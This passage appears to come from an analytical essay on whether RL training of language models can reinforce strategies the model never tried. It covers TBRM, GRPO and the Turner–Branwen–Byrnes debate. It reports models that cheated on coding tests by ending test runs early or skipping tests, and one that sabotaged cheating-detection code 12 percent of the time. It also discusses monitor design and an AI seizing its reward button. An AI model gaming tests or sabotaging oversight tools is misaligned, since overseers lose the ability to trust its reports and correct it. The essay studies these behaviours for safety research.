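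Gwern Branwen made a more general version of this point in the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Alex Turner's March 2024 essay. He noted that a Go program with enough tree search can repeatedly beat a copy of itself, although both have the same weights. Branwen was responding to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who had proposed using a copy of the pretrained model to monitor the trained one. Greenblatt answered that the monitor could also inspect every step of the search. That might catch a bad plan, but it would be a separate safeguard, because the sampled-behavior argument applies to training and not to what a search can find afterward.

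### A value-based method that acts like a policy gradient

Yuan and colleagues' own method, trajectory Bellman residual minimization (TBRM), looks at first like an exception. It treats a language model's logits as Q-values, and it values each situation *s* with a soft version of Q-learning's maximum:

*V*(*s*) = log Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*)

The sum runs over every token, including ones the model has never tried there. For each token *a* in an answer, the method calculates how far the model's estimates are from agreeing with each other:

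*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *r*/β − log π<sub>ref</sub>(*a* | *s*) − *V*(*s*′)

Here π<sub>ref</sub> is a reference model, usually the model before training, *s*′ is the situation after the token, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. If training reduced this error separately for each token, an overrated token could raise the ratings of the tokens before it, as in Q-learning.

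TBRM instead adds up the errors over the whole answer and squares the total. The model's log-probability for a token is *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*), so the values of all the situations in the middle cancel. For an answer τ to a prompt *s*<sub>1</sub>, this leaves

*V*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + log [π(τ) / π<sub>ref</sub>(τ)] − *r*(τ)/β

The update makes the answer more likely if the reward is higher than the first two terms imply, and less likely if it is lower. *V*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) acts as a baseline, and the middle term penalizes moving away from the reference model. So for the sampled-behavior argument, this value-based method is very close to REINFORCE. Overestimating the value of a token halfway through an answer can't give extra credit to the tokens that lead to it.

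Yuan and colleagues report that the method beat GRPO by an average of 1.3 percentage points on six mathematics benchmarks. It also did better than PPO under comparable conditions, with 22.5 percent less training time and 33 percent less GPU memory. It needs only one answer per question, and the answers can come from any policy, including another model. When another model supplies the answers, training can reinforce behavior the learner has never tried, but only if the other model tried it.

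They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the method approaches the best policy that the penalty allows. This policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π<sub>ref</sub>(τ) exp(*r*(τ)/β), so a strategy that is rare in the reference model can be common in the best policy. Suppose the reference model would use a strategy once in 50 trillion answers, and the strategy earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. The best policy uses the strategy about once in 100,000 answers if β is 0.05, and almost every time if β is 0.02.

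The penalty therefore offers little protection once β is small enough. The protection comes from the data, because the update formula contains only the rewards of recorded answers.

A later paper, *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), applies the method to arithmetic. It explains that older methods of this type needed two independent samples of the next situation to get an unbiased gradient. This isn't a problem when a model writes text, because each new token completely determines the next situation, but it could be for an agent that uses websites or talks with people, since the same action can get different responses. Yuan and colleagues' proof assumes that each action completely determines the next situation.

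The table summarizes how each method bears on the argument.

| Method | Where candidate answers come from | What scores them | Must a model produce the behavior before training reinforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, GSPO, Kimi k1.5's method | The model's own samples | A checking program or a reward model | Yes |
| PPO | The model's own samples | The same, with a critic | Yes |
| TBRM | Answers from any policy | The reward received | Yes, but it can be another model |
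| Best-of-*n* selection | The model's own samples | A checking program or a reward model | Selection alone reinforces nothing |
| Tree search at run time | Continuations the model proposes | Usually a learned value estimate | Search alone reinforces nothing |

If a developer trained the model to imitate the search, as AlphaZero does, training could reinforce a continuation that the model had explored but never given as an answer. DeepSeek tried roughly this without success.

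### What the model has already read

The third premise holds fairly well for these methods. The second premise, that an extreme strategy is too improbable to occur in training, is more doubtful, because reinforcement learning starts from a base model trained on a large part of the internet.

In a coding task, a program may run tests and give a reward if they pass. A policy that chose tokens at random would practically never write a command that ends the test program early and makes it report success. A base model might, because it was trained on manuals for the testing software and probably on complaints about people who cheated this way. If one in 10,000 of its answers contains such a command, a run of ten million answers will contain about 1,000 examples.

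Cheating is most likely to spread when a model trains on tasks it can't yet solve. If every honest answer in a GRPO group fails, a cheating answer is the only one with a reward, so it gets a large advantage.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), an OpenAI paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes a reasoning model that learned two such tricks during training on coding tasks. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other told the testing software to skip a test. Both became common across the training tasks because the model had tried them and they worked.

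Anthropic studied the role of prior knowledge more directly in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The researchers taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on coding tests, either by training it on synthetic documents or by describing the tricks in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on some of the company's real coding tasks, chosen because cheating was possible.

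The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. More surprisingly, it also began to behave badly in other ways. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. The training hadn't rewarded sabotage, so this was a side effect of reinforcing other behavior. The side effect largely disappeared when the training prompts described cheating as acceptable, even though the model still learned to cheat.

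The researchers supplied the knowledge and picked vulnerable tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover these tricks in ordinary training. But it's good evidence that text can lead a model to try a strategy, which a policy gradient can then reinforce. OpenAI's model is better evidence that this can happen without anyone arranging it.

Turner has changed his mind about part of this. In 2022, he asked why an agent early in training would think about reward. An agent that puts away trash in a blue room could just as well think about keeping the wall blue, and he saw no reason to expect either thought. In 2025, he conceded that pretraining can give an agent thoughts about reward from the start, and that training on human ratings may well reinforce them. He still considers it an empirical question whether they come to dominate.

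He also argues that cheating on tests is different from what his original essay was about. A model that writes the expected answers into its code has found an unintended solution, whereas one that optimizes reward for its own sake would do something like search for the input its reward model scores highest. Branwen disagrees and has written that models such as Claude cheat on tests because they optimize reward.

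A model that has earned reward by cheating will probably cheat again under either explanation, so seeing it cheat doesn't show which one is right. A better test would be to give the model a scoring flaw that looks nothing like the ones it practiced on. For the sampled-behavior argument, the motive matters less than whether the cheating occurred in training, which it did.

The known examples are also quite simple. Ending a program early takes one line of code, whereas Turner's StarCraft glitch takes a long sequence of actions. Pretraining helps most with strategies that somebody has written down or that the model can assemble from familiar parts. It helps much less with a long sequence that nobody has described, and we don't have good estimates of how likely a capable model is to invent one.

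### The dispute over what comes next

Turner's reassurances in his 2024 essay applied mainly to larger language models lightly trained on human ratings. Greenblatt asked him about rewarding a model for outcomes over a very long time until it learns to pursue goals in many circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because "you train for agency, you might well get agency." A later reviewer objected that developers had already moved past light training and now use reinforcement learning on the model's written reasoning. Most of the 2025 reports described above fit that objection.

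In the discussion under the essay, Quintin Pope, who has often worked with Turner, thought people were too quick to assume that future algorithms will differ from today's. He pointed out that the core structure of the most successful reinforcement learning algorithms had changed little in more than three decades. REINFORCE dates from 1992, PPO is a modified version of it, and researchers at the AI company Cohere had just found that REINFORCE did better than PPO at training language models on human ratings.

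Lawrence Chan, another researcher in the discussion, described an earlier forecast whose failure supports Pope. In the mid-2010s, when the most celebrated results came from deep Q-networks and AlphaGo, many people expected future AI to be model-based. They therefore pictured advanced AI as a system that searches internally for high-reward actions. Chan wrote in 2024 that this expectation had turned out wrong, since nearly everyone was using variants of the policy gradient for the best language models.

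One commenter offered DreamerV3 as a counterexample to Pope, and dismissed the training of language models on human ratings, saying it doesn't build new capabilities. That is no longer a good reason to ignore policy gradients, because training on checkable answers has produced large gains, even if many of them are in reliability at things the model could already do occasionally.

DreamerV3 is a better objection to the sampled-behavior argument because it applies REINFORCE, an existing update rule, to imagined trajectories. Even if Pope is right that the update rule will stay the same, the argument could fail if developers change where the trajectories come from. DreamGym has already made that change on a small scale.

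Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made the opposing forecast in a comment on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. He expects AI systems to evolve toward direct optimization, and thinks most of the danger lies there. Direct optimization searches for the best action, while a trained policy relies on habits it learned from earlier optimization. Turner replied that direct optimization had not worked at scale in the past, and asked why that would change.

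Turner's reply is too strong if it includes games, where search has been extremely successful. For language models, the 2025 reports support his reply. DeepSeek tried to train with search and gave up, and Moonshot AI got good results without search. But two companies' decisions can't show that training language models with search is hopeless, and a better value network might remove one of DeepSeek's main obstacles.

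Pope also thought that people blamed reinforcement learning for problems that come from online learning, in which a system learns from its own new experience. He cited a paper that found offline methods surprisingly robust to badly chosen rewards. Methods that discourage untried actions keep the policy close to the behavior in its data, even when the reward function favors other behavior.

A commenter answered that this protection has a drawback. A system that never learns what happens when it tries something new won't treat new options as opportunities, and companies want AI that can do new things. Another participant pointed out that offline training had taught the simulated robot Hopper to hop continuously even though many of the recorded attempts ended in a fall, so the method isn't limited to copying. The first commenter thought this was only a slight extension of the data, far short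 of the many inventions he expects from advanced AI. The same trade-off applies to the sampled-behavior argument, because whatever helps a system find good strategies nobody has tried will probably help it find bad ones too.

Steve Byrnes expects the most capable systems to learn more like people do. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), he imagines developers pressing a button to reward an AI that has a learned world model, a value function and a planner. He thinks a few presses would make it want more presses, just as one delicious meal is enough to make a person plan to return to the restaurant, book a table and work out which bus to take.

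He answers the objection that AlphaZero needed millions of rewards to get good at Go with "so much the worse for AlphaZero!" People didn't need millions of attempts to reach the moon. They expected good things to follow if they got there, and worked out how to do it.

In Byrnes's account, some experience is still necessary. Telling the AI that the button exists wouldn't be enough, because its value function has to learn from actual presses. But once it values the presses, it can plan a way to get more of them that it has never tried, such as seizing the button. For a system like this, the sampled-behavior argument protects us only until the first few rewards. (Byrnes considers the scheme a terrible plan, which he analyzes because people will be tempted to try it.)

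Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in his answer to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong. He thinks Turner's thesis is true of some systems, but probably not of the ones whose safety should worry us. He accepts that language models are model-free in Turner's sense, but expects developers to turn them into agents with explicit goals. Oliver Sourbut argued in 2022 that model-based systems with "creative exploration" would make bolder leaps, perhaps including tampering with their reward, though Sourbut admitted that he mostly didn't understand how creative exploration works.

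These are forecasts about systems that don't exist yet. The human examples show that an agent can pursue an untried plan after little experience of its reward, but not that AI companies will build such agents in the way Byrnes describes.

Branwen thinks we don't have to wait. He considers language models model-based already, because predicting text teaches them a great deal about how the world works. Herd replied that the definition is unclear outside traditional reinforcement learning, and that it's better to ask which properties of a model lead to which behavior. That seems right. A language model trained with GRPO is model-free in the sense that the update doesn't predict what reward an untried answer would have received. But before acting, the model can write out several plans, predict the result of each and choose one.

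This kind of planning mostly casts doubt on the second premise. The model may immediately try a strategy that would otherwise have taken millions of random attempts to find, and training can reinforce that strategy once it works.

GRPO also blurs the meaning of "tried," because it reinforces the written reasoning along with the final answer. If a model writes that it could edit the tests, decides against it and then solves the problem honestly, the update makes the whole passage more likely, including both the idea of editing the tests and the decision not to. Cheating could therefore become more or less common, but the model will probably bring up the idea more often, even though it has never carried it out.
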